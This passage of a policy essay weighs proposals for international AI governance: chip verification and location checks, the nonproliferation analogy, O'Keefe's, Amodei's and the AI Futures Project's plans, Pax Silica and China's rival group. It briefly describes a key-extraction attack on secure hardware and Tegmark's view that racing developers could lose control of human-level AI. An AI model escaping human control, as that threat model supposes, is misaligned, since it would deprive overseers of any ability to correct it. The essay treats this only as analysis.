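O'Keefe admitted in 2024 that nobody yet knew how robust on-chip mechanisms could be against a well-resourced adversary. Belfield would start with simpler measures: a unique identifier for each advanced chip, a registry of owners, and random audits. Later, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The test would not reveal what the chip was computing, which would protect trade secrets but leave the auditor unable to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

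Checking a chip's location is easier. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has had time to travel at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow response is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that estimates location from such delays. But the software would be optional, and smugglers would not install it.

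These methods also depend on a secret identifying key stored in the chip. A state that physically holds the chip could try to extract the key and use it to answer location checks from a permitted country, or disable the feature. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from servers with current Intel and AMD processors. It also undermined the process for verifying Nvidia chips in such servers. The attack required physical access, which a government would have to machines on its own soil. Location checks could therefore make ordinary smuggling riskier well before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. Inspectors could look for tampering, but only where the host country let them in.

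### Are chips like uranium?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary that does not name O'Keefe's proposal, rejects the nuclear model for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, while AI becomes gradually more valuable as its performance improves.

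O'Keefe had already conceded much of the point about generality when he called the analogy with highly enriched uranium imperfect, "most glaringly" because AI chips have so many more beneficial uses. Refusing to sell chips therefore means giving up a larger market than suppliers of enriched uranium ever had to. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News.

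Critics point to smuggling as an obstacle to withholding chips, and they predict that China will eventually match the allies' chipmaking. Chips are being smuggled, but the nuclear regime had leaks too. India, for example, used a reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for its first nuclear test. Epoch forecasts that China won't catch up in chip production until at least 2030. O'Keefe himself warned that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the regime unless China joined. Belfield's count of suppliers shows that very few companies can make the chips, but the critics are more concerned with what happens to the chips after they leave the factory.

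The argument about degrees partly supports O'Keefe's case. If every improvement in AI has some value, keeping a rival a year behind is worth something even if the rival catches up later. But he was mainly worried about catastrophe, where there may well be a threshold, such as the point at which a model gives an attacker enough help to build a biological weapon. A model past that threshold stays dangerous after better ones appear.

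### How long can denial last?

Controls can keep a country behind the frontier for as long as the allies make much more compute than it does. Permanently denying it a particular capability is harder, because the compute needed to reproduce that capability falls as training methods improve. The commentary in AI Frontiers makes this point without giving figures, so the rate in this example is invented. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability to a third each year. An excluded state with only a fraction of the compute the first developer used could reproduce the capability once the requirement fell to that fraction.

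| Excluded state's compute, as a share of what the capability first needed | Wait if its compute stays fixed | Wait if its compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/25 | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Cutting the state's compute from 1/25 to 1/100 would take a lot of enforcement but add only 1.3 years to the wait in the middle column and about nine months in the last. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences. Even Anthropic, which strongly favours controls, hopes for a lead of only 12 to 24 months over China.

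The example assumes the excluded state has to train the model itself. Stealing or distilling an existing model could shorten the wait considerably. If any developer, Chinese or American, published the weights of a model with the dangerous capability, a state with enough chips to run it would not have to wait at all.

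## Would states join such a regime, and how have critics and governments responded?

The allies' dominance in chips gives them something to offer other countries, but those countries would still have to want the deal. O'Keefe's proposal has drawn little direct response. On the Lawfare podcast, host Kevin Frazier asked O'Keefe whether nonproliferation was just a new "neocolonialism", with the United States once again telling everyone else to trust it.

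O'Keefe took the charge seriously and said it was why he had put benefit-sharing ahead of nonproliferation. He replied that the current path is also unjust, because rich countries are set to keep most of AI's benefits while exposing the whole world to its worst risks. He accepted that safety rules could become an excuse for protectionism, and that without benefit-sharing the scheme ran a huge risk of being unjust. His argument therefore does not justify adopting the controls alone.

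A Harvard law student was more enthusiastic in JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*. She thinks the plan has a strong chance of success, but she asks what the United States would gain from sharing its most advanced technology, since recipients might give nothing back or even use it against the United States. She answers that moving first would stop China from making a similar offer and gathering its own group of states. China launched such a group in July 2026, so an American offer would now have to compete with it.

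She also worries that excluded countries could develop their own chips and form rival blocs, so she would invite some countries that are not fully like-minded but could become technologically independent. China fits that description better than any other country, though she doesn't say so.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on democracies to form a global coalition around AI. The coalition's rules would apply to his company, which would also benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. His plan has the same three elements as O'Keefe's but differs in most of the details.

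| | O'Keefe | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | A central body issues standards for catastrophic risks, and members write them into law | Members coordinate their own rules, ideally with independent testing and a power to block releases |
| Benefits | Leading states must contribute, and recipients help design the programmes | Members use trade and regulatory policy, such as joint approval of new drugs |
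| Denial | Keep high-risk AI from all nonmembers | Keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries |
| Membership | Most states willing to follow the rules | Democracies first, then others that meet the standards |
| Compliance | Inspections, peer review and possible expulsion | Coordination among sovereign states, with no inspectorate |
| Military cooperation | None proposed | Joint work on drones, cyberdefence and intelligence |

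The resemblance is poor evidence that O'Keefe influenced Amodei, because Amodei does not mention him and O'Keefe had said that his ideas were already circulating. Both men looked to Atoms for Peace as a precedent, and in 2024 Amodei called an earlier version of his coalition "a bit analogous" to it.

The military cooperation in Amodei's plan is the difference that most affects who could join. China could in principle sign up to O'Keefe's safety agreement, but joining Amodei's plan would mean entering a defence partnership aimed partly at China itself, and China would first have to renounce AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but these terms make it unlikely that China, the most important country to include, will do so.

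Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a coalition would struggle with verification and legitimacy. It could inspect its own members, but a dangerous project may be outside the coalition. It would also expect countries to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although their weak health systems and cyber defences leave them especially exposed. He adds that the nuclear treaties included rivals as well as allies.

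O'Keefe's plan answers the point about legitimacy better than Amodei's, because he wanted the recipients of benefits to help shape the whole package from the beginning. It does little to verify what non-members are doing, and relies instead on keeping chips away from states the regime can't inspect. That works only as long as the chip controls are effective.

Ryan would start with a United Nations process and eventually give a body broader than any coalition the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. He concedes that verification is hard, noting that the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, after a decade of negotiations. But he doesn't explain why Washington or Beijing would accept the body's authority over their own companies, the problem that had led O'Keefe to reject a world regulator.

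The physicist Max Tegmark attacked Amodei's earlier version, which urged democracies to gain an advantage by "scaling quickly", in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Tegmark argues that if the West races, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He expects developers to build AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks before anyone knows how to control it, in which case even the winner would lose control.

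He proposes instead that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could freely develop AI that people can control, but could not deploy anything more powerful until they had given numerical safety guarantees, like those that regulators demand of nuclear reactors. Once the United States and China had both adopted such standards, they would have reason to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

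This criticism applies less to O'Keefe, who would regulate the members' own developers and does not call for speed. He and Tegmark disagree more about whether states will regulate without an agreement. O'Keefe thinks competition will tempt them to keep their rules loose. Tegmark can point to China, which had rules for generative AI in force by August 2023, a year before the European Union's AI Act. But Tegmark's plan also ends with powerful states imposing standards on weaker ones, so Frazier's criticism of O'Keefe applies to it too.

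### China as a founding member

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would start with China. Its Plan A, released on July 9, 2026, calls for delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). In *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and data centres' electricity use. They would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors and install monitoring equipment. The two countries would then raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities together.

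The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them to train a military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares some of Washington's fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Plan A therefore replaces the exclusion of China with mutual inspection. It also gives countries other than the United States and China less say than O'Keefe would. They would become what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", receiving data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules. He describes the places outside the two powers that make AI chips as "client states kept on very short leashes". O'Keefe, though, wanted procedures to protect such allies from the United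 States.

Politics is the weak point of such a regime. According to Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that two countries can share a fear without each having an incentive to keep a bargain about it. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan covers chip monitoring in detail but lacks real procedures for making decisions. O'Keefe's plan has a similar gap, since he proposed that members negotiate standards but did not explain how they would settle disagreements.

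The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) opposes regulation even if China agrees to it. It argues that Beijing accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to block enforcement, so rules would bind the United States more tightly than China. This is a good reason to distrust promises, but a weaker objection to Plan A, which assumes that both sides will cheat if they can and relies on auditors inside the data centres.

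Some analysts propose much less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue that followed the 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi to remain an exchange of technical practices and not cover export controls. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. Either approach could begin without a treaty, but neither would give one country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

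O'Keefe did not rule out admitting China. He warned that a Chinese chip industry would weaken a regime that excluded China, and he thought that agreements might one day have to include ideological rivals, as they did in the Cold War.

The allies have the most to offer China while it is short of chips, which probably means before 2030, but the regime will need China most after the shortage ends, when Beijing has less reason to accept terms that others wrote. If O'Keefe is right that China may eventually have to join, the allies should probably discuss its membership well before they think they need it.

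### Can members trust a government to regulate its own industry?

O'Keefe hoped for private development and good-faith regulation of frontier AI. Development is still largely private, but governments increasingly treat companies' models as strategic assets.

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models tests the assumption about good faith. Washington cracked down on a national champion, whereas O'Keefe had feared it would go easy on one. In October, a Lawfare article called the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system, although the president's executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

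Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would apply a common standard to any dangerous system that a company developed or deployed on their territory. The June order, though strict, distinguished between users by nationality, so it would have let an American use a model that a British hospital could not. Allied governments had no shared body in which to contest it. The Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* observes that the episode cast doubt on whether the American-led coalition could be trusted.

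The assumption about private developers would be harder to defend if governments followed Amodei's advice. His coalition would build up classified computing power and AI-powered drones, so its members' armed forces would be among the biggest users of frontier AI. Those governments would hardly welcome foreign inspectors at a military data centre. Plan A deals with this more directly by requiring nearly all chips to go to sites that both sides audit. That would presumably mean letting Chinese auditors see some of the Pentagon's computing, which may be one reason Plan A rates its own odds so low.

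### What governments have built

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have rationed AI chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies and partners could have bought them almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought practically none. All other countries would have faced limits. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

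The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The complaint about status is relevant to O'Keefe's plan because the rule sorted countries without first offering them a bargain, and many in the middle tier were American partners.

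Its successor is Pax Silica, a partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the European Union joined in June.

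Pax Silica is broad but requires little of its members. Jeffrey Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In June, 35 countries and other economies signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation regulation", wider access to compute and joint exports of AI technology. It contains no rules against catastrophic risk. The partnership is somewhat at odds with O'Keefe's first commitment, since it encourages members to compete for investment by offering the light regulation that he wanted them to avoid.

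In November, a smaller group went further on security when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Half the signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have the most control over chipmaking, did not sign.

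Members get rather little in return. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it had been spent. The fund is for minerals, manufacturing and supply chains. If it were spent entirely on AI chips instead, it would buy about 8,300 chips at $30,000 each. The United States also promotes "full-stack" export packages of hardware, models and applications, as the South China Morning Post reported, but these are mainly a way to win customers for American companies.

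Membership offers little protection from American chip restrictions. Singapore was an original member and signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, but four days later it came under the new American licence requirement for most advanced chips. So did Brazil, a founding member of China's rival organisation.

Even investment can be unwelcome if the people it affects have little say. Tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). A government that chooses a data centre from O'Keefe's menu of benefits may likewise not satisfy the people who live next to it.

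China's World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China had proposed it a year earlier but did not secure formal approval at the time. President Xi used the launch to promote Chinese open-weight models.

A downloadable model frees a poorer country from dependence on a supplier, because the supplier can't take it back. From O'Keefe's perspective, that also means a state could keep the benefit after breaking its promises. Beijing may be reconsidering this kind of access too. In August it was weighing limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition if they sign*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

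| | Safety regulation | Benefit-sharing | Nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (repealed) | No duty on states to regulate AI | Easier chip purchases for favoured countries | Limits on chips and some model weights |
| Pax Silica | Favours light regulation | Mostly investment and trade | Talks on technology security, without binding controls |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China calls for cooperation on regulation | China promotes free models | Free models work against it |

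### Choosing sides

Governments have so far joined these groups partly because membership requires little of them. The Asia Society describes Singapore's signature as an easy way to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Chips for Peace would require much more, since members would have to pass laws, accept inspections and give up some exports. The number of countries in Pax Silica is therefore a poor indication of how many would accept O'Keefe's terms.

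Washington may soon make states choose between the American coalition and a competing one. The same Reuters report described a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not belong to both. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read. Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals that the United States wants, was the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

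China objects to the whole approach. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Critics could make the same accusation against O'Keefe's regime, but its supporters could reply that any state willing to meet the safety standards may join. Supporters of the draft letter could not give that reply, because the letter would exclude Kazakhstan for its choice of partners, however carefully Kazakhstan regulated AI.
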